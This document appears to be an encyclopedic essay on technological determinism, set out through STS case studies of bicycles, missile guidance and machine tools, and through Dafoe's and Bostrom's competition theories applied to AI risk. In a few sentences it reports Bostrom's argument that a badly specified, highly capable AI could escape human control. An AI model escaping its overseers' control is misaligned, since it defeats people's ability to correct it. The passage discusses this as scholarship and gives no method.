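# Technological determinism and the divide between science and technology studies and AI risk research

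## The two research traditions and what technological determinism means

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic, or that it shapes society more than society shapes it. The idea is older than its name. Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* opens with a line from Karl Marx that links the hand-mill to the feudal lord and the steam-mill to the industrial capitalist. According to Chandler's *Technological or Media Determinism*, the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who died in 1929, apparently coined the term.

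Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) have argued against technological determinism for about forty years. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) reason from trends in computing, forecasts of capability and the incentives of competing firms and states, and their critics call that reasoning determinist. The dispute matters because it affects how people should respond to AI. If the course of AI is largely fixed, it makes sense to prepare for it. But if people can still choose what to build, a researcher who tells them otherwise may discourage them from choosing.

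### The fields

STS is the academic field that studies how social groups and institutions shape science and technology, and are shaped by them. It grew out of the history, sociology and philosophy of science in the 1960s and 1970s. Its learned society, the Society for Social Studies of Science, was founded in 1975 with the sociologist Robert K. Merton as its first president. The field turned from science to technology in 1984, when Pinch and Bijker proposed in *The social construction of facts and artefacts* that artefacts be treated as social products, as sociologists already treated scientific facts. Two of their concepts became standard. "Interpretative flexibility" means that different groups understand the same object differently, and so see different faults to correct; their example was the early bicycle. A "closure mechanism" is whatever ends the disagreement and leaves one design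 in place. This work gave rise to social constructivism, which holds that social groups, their interests and their interpretations determine which designs succeed. *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)* (Pittinsky, 2019) notes that a 1985 collection by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman gave a related approach its name. MacKenzie and Wajcman complained that social scientists studied the effects of technology but neglected the prior question of what had shaped it. Wajcman (2002), in *Addressing technological change*, later described technology and society as constituting each other, and found that most social theory was still determinist.

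AI risk scholarship studies how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and includes technical safety research and related governance work. As early as 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this idea into a research subject. Bostrom argued that a system far more capable than people could escape their control if it pursued a goal that its makers had specified badly. The political scientist Allan Dafoe published an AI governance research agenda in 2018 and was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he began his academic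 career working on technological determinism, so he knows both sides of the dispute at first hand.

AI safety is the research community centred on preventing severe harm from present and future capable AI systems. It overlaps heavily with AI risk scholarship, which is a subject rather than a community, though much of the community's work is engineering that makes no long-range forecasts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, did a lot to bring in people who build machine learning systems. It described accidents in everyday terms, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective includes nothing about vases.

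AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2021 Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended the criticism to large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots".

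### A theory of society and a theory of technology

MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), who oppose technological determinism, draw a useful distinction between two forms of it in *Introductory essay*, written for the second edition of their collection. One is a theory of society, which says that technology drives social change, and the other is a theory of technology, which says that technology changes independently of society. They think the theory of society is partly right but reject the theory of technology.

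MacKenzie and Wajcman use the stirrup to test technological determinism as a theory of society. The historian Lynn White had argued that the stirrup led to feudalism among the Franks. In his account, it let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off, but fighting this way required expensive horses, armour and training, so Frankish society reorganised itself around a landed elite who could supply them. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. The stirrup was one cause of the change among the Franks, but other conditions also had to be in place, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and the possibility of seizing land to hand out to knights.

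MacKenzie and Wajcman make two arguments against the determinist theory of technology. First, they argue that science does not determine which machines get built, though people often picture engineers as simply applying the facts that scientists discover. The watermill, the spinning jenny and even the steam engine owed little to earlier science, and when engineers do use science, they apply it to problems they have chosen for other reasons. Second, they deny that technology has an inner logic by which old devices dictate new ones. They grant that new devices mostly come from old ones. The turbojet, for example, was new to aircraft but built on long work on water and gas turbines. But they see an existing machine as a resource that engineers can use in more than one way.

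The argument about resources is convincing about designs but weaker on the order in which broad classes of technology appear. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power, and the argument doesn't make that easier to imagine.

A person can also believe the half of determinism that says technology shapes society without believing the half that says technology develops by itself. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people choose technologies and later discover consequences they did not know they were choosing. His example was nuclear power fuelled with plutonium, which he thought would increase pressure for state surveillance to prevent theft. MacKenzie and Wajcman report that the prediction failed, since uranium did not run out and the modest recycling of spent fuel had not restricted civil liberties. They still accept the form of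 his argument, which does not require believing that reactors develop by themselves.

### Hard, soft and law-like

Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguish hard from soft determinism in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection of thirteen essays they edited. According to Conley's course notes, *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, hard determinism locates the power to bring about change in technological advance itself, while soft determinism holds that technology acts within a social, economic, political and cultural setting.

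David Gunkel, quoted in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016), says that hard determinism makes technology "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change", while soft determinism makes it a key factor that may help change along. Sufficiency and necessity are very different claims. If the stirrup was sufficient for feudalism, feudalism should have appeared wherever the stirrup did, but Anglo-Saxon England had stirrups without feudalism. If the stirrup was only necessary, feudalism could not have appeared without it, and the English case is irrelevant. Much historical criticism of determinism relies on counterexamples of this kind, which refute sufficiency but not the weaker claims. Paragas and Lin prefer to speak of a continuum between technological and social determinism, with most real theories somewhere along it.

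Bruce Bimber's essay in the same collection takes the word apart differently. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of the book, lists his three accounts:

- On the norm-based account, technology runs on because a society has come to judge everything by efficiency or profit and has stopped asking other questions.
- The law-like account, which Bimber calls nomological, says that given the machines, a certain society follows, as an effect follows a physical cause.
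- The unintended-consequences account rests on the observation that technologies have effects nobody planned or foresaw, and that these escape control.

Bimber thinks only the law-like account should be called technological determinism, because determinism strictly means that events follow from earlier conditions regardless of what people want. In the norm-based account, the outcome depends on people's values, so a change of values would change it. Unforeseen effects show that people are poor at prediction, but they don't show that a law was in force, and wars and tax reforms have unforeseen effects too. After testing the idea on the long quarrel over whether Marx was a determinist, Bimber concludes that a theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible, and recommends dropping the term.

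That verdict removes from the discussion most of what people worry about. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) points out that critics often treat Winner and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul as believers in fixed laws of technological development, but that both held something close to the norm-based view. They thought technology had become autonomous because societies had neglected to subject it to political scrutiny. Societies could, at least in principle, resume that scrutiny.

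Two further essays in the collection tried to say when each outlook applies. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, proposed "technological momentum". He argued that social choices explain young systems well and that determinism describes mature ones better, because large systems gain inertia as they age. Thomas Misa attributed the difference to the scale of study. Broad determinist patterns disappear when a historian looks at single firms and people, but close study also hides the broad patterns, so he recommended studying institutions that stand between the firm and the market.

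Dafoe's 2015 article placed these strands in a broader group of ideas, several of which he discussed with 80,000 Hours. Technological politics is the use of design to get one's way with other people. Examples include the boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot, and the allegation that the planner Robert Moses built bridges on the roads to New York's beaches too low for buses, to keep out people without cars. Dafoe calls this the easiest variety to accept, and few in STS would object to it, since people remain fully in control. Dafoe illustrates Hughes's idea of technological momentum with an American city so spread out around the car that a dense centre becomes hard to recover. A third variety is unintended consequences. The move to farming may be an example, because the typical person's health and welfare probably fell for a long time afterwards, and it is hard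 to believe that anyone intended this.

Dafoe is most interested in technological determinism as a large-scale pattern. Over long periods, the leading civilisations have commanded more energy, put up taller buildings, made stronger materials and travelled faster. He cites the journalist Robert Wright's observation that the deeper archaeologists dig, the simpler the societies they find. Case studies of inventors do not explain a pattern this large, and Dafoe thinks STS was wrong to dismiss it. His own proposal, military-economic adaptationism, is that competition between states and firms pushes societies towards whatever technologies confer an advantage. He also holds that constructivists and determinists can both be right, at different scales. That would reconcile them in theory, but they still disagree about the scale at which the important decisions about AI are made.

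### A critic's term

Few people call themselves technological determinists. Chandler warns students that sociologists use the label as an insult. Weinberger (2015), in *Technology affects us*, notes that people rarely apply it to themselves, then accepts it for himself, but only in a moderate form. Bimber's critique treats Heilbroner's essay as representative of the law-like view, yet Heilbroner said explicitly that machines do not make all of history. Dotson doubts that law-like determinists exist outside the popular media.

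Dafoe met this attitude as a doctoral student at Cornell, in one of the field's leading departments. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to explain the large patterns but was told that this was technological determinism, a straw man that no serious person defended. In his view, people seldom debated the issue directly because the constructivists had the tools of ethnography and asked questions those tools could answer.

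Even if scholars have abandoned determinism, much of the public has not, and the historian G. Pascal Zachary finds it everywhere in talk about AI. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), Zachary examines a video lecture that the American senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders says everyone agrees that AI will transform the country, and Zachary objects that this treats AI as a force from outside society. Yet in the same lecture Sanders says that people disagree strongly about what the effects will be, and he proposes a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich to change them. The term "determinist" therefore fits his assumption that the technology will arrive, but not his view that its results are a matter for politics.

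Zachary also criticizes STS, reviving a complaint that Winner made some 25 years earlier. Winner found the field inward-looking. He wrote that its concepts worked well for reconstructing past choices but seemed ineffective for current ones.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

STS scholars have a practical reason for caring about a doctrine they consider dead. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that people who believe technology changes on its own will think about how to adapt to it and forget that they could shape it. Dotson describes a vicious circle in which citizens and officials who regard a technology as unavoidable confine government to helping people adjust. Without opposition, the technology then does determine events, which makes the belief look correct. Dotson's example, taken from the historian Shane Hamilton, is the word "agribusiness". People who used it in mid-century America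 presented large corporate farming as the next stage of progress. The word helped justify policies that favoured such farming, and those policies helped bring it about.

A self-fulfilling expectation is a forecast that comes true partly because people act on it. Merton's classic 1948 account describes a sound bank that fails because a rumour of failure leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The atomic bomb is a less direct example, from technology. Zachary's Technology and Society article recalls Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that bombs of a new type might be possible and drawing attention to Germany's uranium. The warning helped to start the American programme, which aimed to build the weapon before Germany did. Germany never mounted a sustained effort, but the mistaken fear of a German bomb helped to produce the American one.

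A forecast that AI will reach some level by a certain year may come true because progress follows a regular course, or because the forecast drew in the money and talent that made it come true. Correct predictions alone don't show which explanation is right. Even a self-fulfilling forecast may be hard to resist, because rivals who are watching one another may each have good reason to act on an expectation that all of them would prefer to be false.

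### Four claims about AI

The term "technological determinism" covers so much that it is better to ask about four separate claims. The first is that if a capability is possible, someone will build it. The second is about roughly when that will happen. The third is that people will adopt the capability widely once it exists. The fourth is that its consequences are fixed, so no choice about design, law or use would change them much.

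Suppose Marta plans elderly care in a large city and is considering a robot that could lift, wash and feed a frail person at home without human help. She is sure that someone will build it, because nothing in physics forbids it and many firms want to sell it. She will not guess the decade, which she thinks depends on research money and on what insurers agree to cover. Nor does she assume that the robot will spread, since the health ministry could require a human carer in the room and families might refuse the machine. She can also imagine one city using the robots to cancel visits and leave people alone, and another using them to give carers time to sit and talk. Marta believes that the robot's invention is inevitable but that its timing, spread and consequences are not, so calling her a determinist, or denying that she is one, would tell her colleagues very little.

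The distinction also shows what common arguments against determinism leave unproven. Dotson observes that if everything possible were bound to happen, no promising technology would ever fail, yet many have. But many of those technologies were built and then failed to sell, which counts against the claim that adoption is inevitable. A counterexample to the claim that building is inevitable would be a capability within reach that nobody developed. Denying that a technology's consequences are fixed also does not settle how to regulate it. Advocates of "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that new technologies should be legal by default, partly accept that nobody can foresee what an invention will do, but they conclude that regulators should wait, which is not what STS scholars intended.

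Warnings about AI often depend on a condition that their critics overlook. A researcher who says that a very capable system trained by present methods would probably escape control is predicting the result of one way of building it. The same researcher may think that other methods would be safe or that governments could forbid the project, and someone who publishes a warning to prevent a disaster presumably believes it can be prevented. The suspicion of determinism is more justified when the claims are about whether and when such systems will be built, and when the writer treats competition as a force that no agreement could restrain.

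How far each of the four claims holds for AI is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from claim to claim. Why the two fields are divided is a separate question. STS contributed to AI ethics but had little part in AI safety, even though STS and AI risk scholarship both study how technologies go wrong and both distrust the assurances of the people who sell them. Disagreement over the four claims could explain this split, but so could separate departments, funders and professional networks.

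## Detailed histories of single technologies

STS scholars came to reject technological determinism largely through case studies. Historians and sociologists who studied the early development of particular machines kept finding several workable designs at once, and users who disagreed about what the machine was for. If technology developed by its own logic, engineers would have converged on one sound design, with some failures along the way. The best-known of these histories concern the bicycle, the guidance of nuclear missiles and the automation of machine tools. Each depends on a judgment about whether the rejected designs would have worked, because otherwise people had no real choice between designs.

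### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker turned to single artefacts after broader surveys had failed. They describe two American attempts to measure how far new technology depends on basic science. Project Hindsight, funded by the Defense Department, found that most technological growth came from projects with a practical mission and from engineering. The National Science Foundation then funded Project TRACES, which found that most of this growth came from basic research. Each result suited its sponsor, and critics thought both studies lacked rigour. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the researchers had asked the wrong question by treating science and technology as two well-defined things.

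They borrowed their method from the sociology of science, particularly David Bloor's rule that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Physicists accepted X-rays and eventually rejected N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist can't explain belief in X-rays by their existence and belief in N-rays by the gullibility of the believers, but must explain both in terms of social life. Applied to machines, the rule forbids saying that a design won because it worked better. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defends this by arguing that "working" is an outcome of the process, and so part of what the sociologist has to explain.

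*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes three stages of the analysis. The sociologist first shows that people understood the object in different ways, then identifies how they settled on one version, and finally connects the outcome to the wider society. The first stage begins with "relevant social groups", each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the object. For the high-wheeled "Ordinary" bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, the young athletes who rode it, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling.

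The Ordinary's pedals turned its front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. A 54-inch wheel covered about 4.3 metres per turn, and a 28-inch wheel only about 2.2 metres. Speed therefore required a large wheel, which put the rider high up and far forward, where a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars. Young athletes enjoyed the machine as a way to display skill and courage, while many women and older men saw it as unsafe and stayed off. This difference in what the machine meant to each group is an example of interpretative flexibility. Manufacturers who wanted to sell to the second group tried smaller front wheels, saddles set further back, and tricycles.

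UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, describes two ways in which the disagreement ended. In rhetorical closure, someone announces that the problem no longer exists, as makers did when they advertised improved safety. The other way is to redefine the problem. John Boyd Dunlop, who patented an air-filled tyre in 1888, thought it the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it, since it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and vibration did not bother sport cyclists. But the tyre also turned out to be faster, so sport cyclists adopted it for racing. By 1898 the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame were standard, and people soon took them for granted.

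The main alternative, the high-wheeler, worked, since firms sold it for well over a decade, but the evidence that it could have remained the standard is much weaker. Once makers drove the rear wheel through a chain, a 28-inch wheel could turn about twice for each turn of the pedals and go as far as the high-wheeler's 54-inch wheel. That removed the main technical reason for sitting at a dangerous height. The air tyre raises a similar difficulty, because the racers' interests explain why speed became the test but not why the air tyre was faster. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, later disputed the accuracy of the whole account in an exchange with Pinch and Bijker.

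This is more damaging to some kinds of constructivism than to others. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes a strong version, which keeps Bloor's rule and attributes no powers to machines, from a mild version, which allows physical facts to be part of the explanation. Brey also includes actor-network theory, whose followers treat devices and natural forces as participants alongside people. The mild version fits the bicycle best, because riders chose what they wanted from a bicycle and the properties of chains and tyres then limited which designs could provide it.

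### Missile guidance

MacKenzie's work on nuclear missiles belongs to the mild version. An inertial guidance system steers a missile without any signal from outside. Accelerometers measure each change in speed, while gyroscopes detect the missile's rotation so that small motors can hold the measuring platform steady. A computer adds up the changes to find the missile's speed and position. Tiny errors matter because the engines run for only the first few minutes. If the missile is going 0.3 metres per second too fast when they stop, it will miss by at least 540 metres after coasting for half an hour.

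Early American intercontinental missiles typically missed by a mile or more, and the best missiles of the 1980s by about 100 metres. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* traces guidance through a succession of weapons and concludes that this improvement was neither natural nor inevitable. Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed extremely precise gyroscopes and persuaded the armed services that they needed them. Air Force officers who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos had a use for every improvement. Engineers and their funders expected accuracy to keep rising and worked to make it rise, so their expectation was partly self-fulfilling. People have made the same point about Moore's law, the long, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

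Beauman (2020) quotes MacKenzie comparing nuclear politics to office politics, which seem "intricate, devious, and boring" to an outsider. MacKenzie thinks this is why people prefer two simpler stories, which he considers memorable but misleading. He calls them technological determinism, in which technology drives the arms race, and macropolitical determinism, in which the great conflicts between states drive it.

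Some organisations did stop at a lower level of accuracy, which is strong evidence that this alternative was viable. Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, entered service in 1960 and was accurate enough to threaten cities in retaliation but not to destroy silos. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but an error of about a mile for each hour of flight was good enough for them, so makers concentrated on improving cost and reliability instead. The Navy later moved to higher accuracy with Trident II, which entered service in 1990 and can threaten hardened targets. Soviet designers pursued accuracy as well. MacKenzie's history shows that particular people chose accuracy, but it is much harder to show that two rival states would both have gone without it for long.

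### Machine tools

The historian David Noble made a related argument about factories, most fully in *Forces of Production* (1984). A machine tool cuts metal into shape, and after the Second World War engineers had two ways to automate one. With record/playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. With numerical control, a programmer described the part mathematically and converted the description into cutting commands, so a machinist no longer had to make the first part. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Eglash's notes on an essay by Noble, General Electric invented a record/playback system in 1946–47, and the Air Force and MIT worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959.

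Noble argued that numerical control prevailed because it suited powerful people. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts and was willing to pay for them, and managers wanted to move control of the work from the shop floor to the office. Low cost does not explain its success. Eglash reports that the military spent $62 million on development alone, and that the resulting machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms. The developers had assumed the software would be trivial because they did not realise how much unwritten skill machinists used.

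Record/playback existed as working equipment, which is good evidence that it was feasible. Robot makers later used the same principle, with a worker guiding the arm through a movement such as spraying paint. But nobody spent anything like $62 million on developing it for machine tools, so its limits are unknown. It also had a weakness in aircraft work, where some curved surfaces are very hard to cut by hand even once. The military subsidy made the contest unequal, but record/playback might have lost without it too.

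The Society for the History of Technology describes the book's reception as sharply polarised. One dispute was over its claims about workers. James Fallows, who reviewed the book, admired its history of how the machines arrived but was less persuaded by what he took to be its implication, that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of skill. In a published exchange with Fallows, Kuttner, the president of a tooling firm in Michigan, accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but said they had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. He said that numerical control was mostly used by job shops, which make parts to order, and that the work there demanded more skill than before.

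If Fallows read him correctly, Noble rejected determinism about the design of machines but accepted something close to it about their effects. Noble was more careful in his essay, where he argued that how firms actually use a machine depends on struggles between workers and managers on the shop floor, so its effects are open too.

### Consequences and power

Noble's interest in who gained from a machine was less common among the sociologists who followed Pinch and Bijker, and Langdon Winner attacked them for it. He did so in a 1991 conference address called *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. Brey summarises four complaints:

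- Constructivists study how a technology originates and tend to disregard what it does to people afterwards.
- They recognise the groups that helped to shape a technology, but overlook those that it affected and that others had shut out.
- They ignore causes deeper than the actions of particular groups, including cultural and intellectual ones, and any tendency of technology to develop autonomously.
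- They avoid judging whether a technology is good or bad.

Brey replies that most of these complaints are about the research's narrow scope, not its method, and that only the complaint about deeper causes challenges the explanations themselves. That may be too generous to the research. A sociologist who identifies relevant groups by looking for people who mention the artefact will miss anyone who never had a chance to comment on it. If powerful people had already limited which designs were discussed, the sociologist will record an open debate among the few that remained. Missing the excluded groups can therefore make the explanation wrong as well as incomplete.

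Aibar answers Winner more directly. He says that constructivists refuse to explain a machine's success by its efficiency, but that this does not commit them to thinking all machines equally acceptable. He also denies that they ignore power, since they know that groups have unequal resources and that closure is seldom democratic. Their histories show people other than engineers influencing designs, so in principle weaker groups could do the same. Because no design is ever settled for good, there is no moment after which democratic control comes too late. But Aibar concedes that his colleagues showed too little explicit concern with politics, and warns that the field could become purely academic.

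*The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique of Pinch and Bijker's framework, draws on organisational sociology and political economy to try to account for the influence of social structure, which the framework had left out. Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, criticises some determinist scholarship for explaining history by a single cause and for treating technology as coming from outside society. He thinks that a study of cultural attitudes alone can also rely on a single cause. The slogan "permissionless innovation", for example, spread partly because large corporations and conservative donors built up think tanks and public relations firms that promoted such ideas. He also observes that social movements often lack the resources to defeat fossil-fuel companies and need allies such as small businesses, trade unions or technology firms.

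Hess's examples suggest that a technology can be nearly impossible to change even when engineers know how to build it differently, because nobody who wants the different version has the money or the votes to get it. Constructivist histories are much better at showing whether an alternative was technically possible than at showing whether its supporters had the means to get it adopted.

### The scale of the study

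Thomas Misa and Allan Dafoe both doubt that close study could settle whether technology drives history. Misa, who traced the disagreement to the scale of study, wrote that a causal role for machines is not even possible in a close study. If Misa is right, the failure of case studies to find technology driving history is weak evidence against the idea, because they would have failed to find it even if it were true.

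Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who work close to daily life tend to conclude that individuals, decisions and ideas matter most, while those who study long periods tend to reach more determinist conclusions. He called this a robust finding about the literature. He gives military competition as an example of what close study misses, because it is pervasive over centuries but most years have no war to observe. People internalise the threat and act on it in advance, so an observer may attribute their behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

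Dafoe's 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, included a systematic review of 60 references, according to its dataset record. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" within three leading STS journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*) and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each. This design suits one of the article's conclusions, that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. It is less suitable for testing whether a study's scale predicts its conclusions in general, because economists and political scientists who study long-run trends mostly publish elsewhere, and many never use the phrase. Even a firm correlation would not show that scale causes the conclusions, because scholars who already believe in human choice may prefer to study people making choices.

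To explain why broad patterns deserve attention, Dafoe imagines three groups studying waves. One knows that wind ripples water, and another knows that falling rocks make waves. The third notices that, all over the world, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when it is on the horizon. This group doesn't know how the Moon could move water, but the others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, because neither wind nor rocks can explain the tide. Galileo made this mistake when he rejected Kepler's suggestion that the Moon causes tides. Newton supplied the mechanism only half a century later.

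The tides analogy shows that a pattern can be real before anyone can explain it. It is much harder to establish whether a given pattern in history resembles the tides. Tides rise and fall every day on separate coasts, so an observer can test a prediction thousands of times. Human history has happened only once, and societies have copied one another throughout.

Constructivists reply that a large pattern is an abstraction until someone shows which people carried it forward, and why. They argue that historians who examine a decision closely find people with interests and ideas, and never find technology making the decision itself. MacKenzie's book is a good example of this kind of history. He took a trend that looked like a law and traced it to a laboratory, its patrons and its customers.

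Dafoe accepts that the pattern needs a mechanism, and proposes competition between states and firms. This is close to the macropolitical determinism that MacKenzie rejected, but the two accounts could both be true. If officers paid for better gyroscopes because they feared Soviet missiles, competition had its effect through office politics. To separate the accounts, a historian needs a case in which the competition was absent or took another form. Civil aviation is close to such a case, because airlines competed on cost and did not need the accuracy required to destroy missile silos. There, the pursuit of ever greater accuracy largely stopped, which fits Dafoe's explanation at least as well as MacKenzie's.

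The history of Britain's electricity supply, which Thomas Hughes studied, shows the effects of both local choice and wider pressure. As Dafoe retells it, the early British system used local power plants under local control, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. When this became too expensive, Britain built a national grid. Dafoe places this change in the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the body that built the grid, so ordinary economic pressure explains more of the change than he suggests.

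Hughes's idea of technological momentum helps explain why the local systems lasted so long. Owners had paid for the plants, engineers had learned to run them, and local authorities wanted to keep control. People with something to lose are enough to make a system hard to change, without technology having a will of its own. Dafoe accepts that momentum exists but thinks scholars exaggerate how much early choices matter. He doubts, for instance, that heavy early investment in electric cars or wind power would have changed the course of development much, because the alternatives to them were more viable at the time.

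### What a case study can test

Of the four claims about AI, case studies bear most directly on the claim that consequences are fixed. Record/playback would have left machinists with a skill that numerical control moved to programmers, so the choice of design affected who had authority at work. Case studies also provide some evidence about adoption, because airlines chose not to buy a level of accuracy that engineers could have supplied. A single history provides little evidence about timing, since it doesn't show when someone else would have made the same machine.

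These histories provide the least evidence about whether someone will build a capability once it is possible. The rival designs in each history were different ways of doing roughly the same thing. If record/playback had won, factories would still have had automatic machine tools, and Britain had electricity both before and after the national grid. Having several workable designs may even make the general capability more likely to arrive, because if one fails, others remain. Evidence that the choice of design was open is therefore compatible with the belief that some version was bound to appear.

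The same limit applies to AI. A close history of one model could show that its developers might have chosen different training data, a different product or more human oversight. It could not show that highly capable AI would not have appeared without those developers. Dafoe argues that the basic methods for training neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that once it was, someone was likely to discover their value fairly soon. A historian could challenge that view by finding a capability that people could have built but did not, or one that they had and lost. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later explored the second possibility by asking whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

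## Models of competition and selection

The histories of bicycles, missiles and machine tools show people choosing between designs, but they don't explain why groups that choose separately so often end up with the same capabilities. Theories of competition offer an explanation based on the incentives of firms and states, which depend on what they stand to gain from a technology and what they stand to lose if only their rivals have it.

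### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom stated a very general version, the technological completion conjecture, in his essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and repeated it in *Superintelligence*. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A basic capability is something like crossing an ocean by air, which many different machines might provide. Bostrom gives no dates, so the conjecture amounts to the first of the four claims about AI, that someone will build what is possible, without the second claim about when.

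The conjecture looks plausible when many groups decide separately, but much less so when they can bind one another. Suppose ten states could each build a device, and each has a 2 percent chance per decade of deciding to build it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain for a century is only about 13 percent. If they decide as a single body, it is about 82 percent.

Bostrom recognised two ways his conjecture could be wrong. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however hard people tried, or people might leave one undeveloped even though research continued. The dispute over determinism is about the second possibility. A permanent ban on one capability while other research continued would refute the conjecture. But people could only ever observe that a ban had lasted so far, and a defender could always call it a delay. The conjecture is therefore a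 poor guide to policy over a few decades, where a delay may be all that anyone wants.

Even if every capability will arrive eventually, people can still influence the order. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. Allan Dafoe, discussing it with 80,000 Hours, gave the example of the seatbelt, which could have been invented before the car. He thinks the whole field of AI safety depends on this idea, but he doubts how often it can work. Someone has to identify two viable paths at a point where a little effort would decide between them, and then predict where each leads. Investors already pay well for knowledge of the next viable step, so neglected opportunities should be rare, and people have a poor record of predicting the effects of technologies.

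### Competition as a filter

Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism explains what drives people to acquire a capability, which the conjecture does not. Lynn White, the historian of the stirrup, wrote that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to enter. Dafoe accepts this but adds that military and economic competition forces people through. Many groups may ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

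Dafoe describes several levels of selection. At the lowest level, people are free to do as they like, so an artist can invent a new kind of art without asking anyone. For it to spread everywhere, she will need money and no opposition from powerful groups. A way of life also needs resources, so it must survive economic competition and, over the centuries, its neighbours' armies. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above all of these levels, because a society could defeat every rival and still exhaust the land it lives on.

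Each higher level removes some of what people try at the levels below. On this account, competition works as a filter that several quite different societies might pass through. This is a weaker claim than law-like determinism, and how much weaker depends on how severe the competition is. A society can refuse a technology that gives its users a small advantage and live with the disadvantage for generations, but if the advantage is overwhelming, the refusal may not last a decade.

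To explain how the threat of war has an effect even in peacetime, Dafoe uses the idea of "vicarious selection", which a historian of aviation applied to aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs cheaply, without building a series of planes to see which ones crash. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and reform its army before anyone attacks.

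A war game is a less reliable test than a wind tunnel. Air in the tunnel behaves like air outside, but a war game depends on what its designers believe about the enemy. If those beliefs are wrong, the government will adapt to a threat that does not exist, as the Americans did when they feared a German atomic bomb. To explain what a government builds in peacetime, a historian therefore has to find out how officials formed their beliefs about their rivals, and STS scholars are good at answering that kind of question.

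Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, asked whether Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really chooses its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era and that a more global culture has changed the pressures on states. But he thinks the pressure remains, because a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still move domestic politics. This matters for AI because the strength of competition has varied over time, so its past strength does not establish how strong it is now.

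### Tokugawa and Meiji Japan

To test his theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Japanese armies had used firearms heavily in the sixteenth-century civil wars. In Dafoe's account, the shogunate then gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. Japan kept a feudal order with the samurai at the top, and its rulers wanted little contact with foreigners.

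In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind, and demanded that Japan open to trade. He returned early the next year with more ships. The upheaval that followed ended with the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which replaced the shogunate with a government under the emperor. The new rulers sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and within decades Japan was a great power. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese did choose their own course, but only as long as Western states chose not to force a different one on them.

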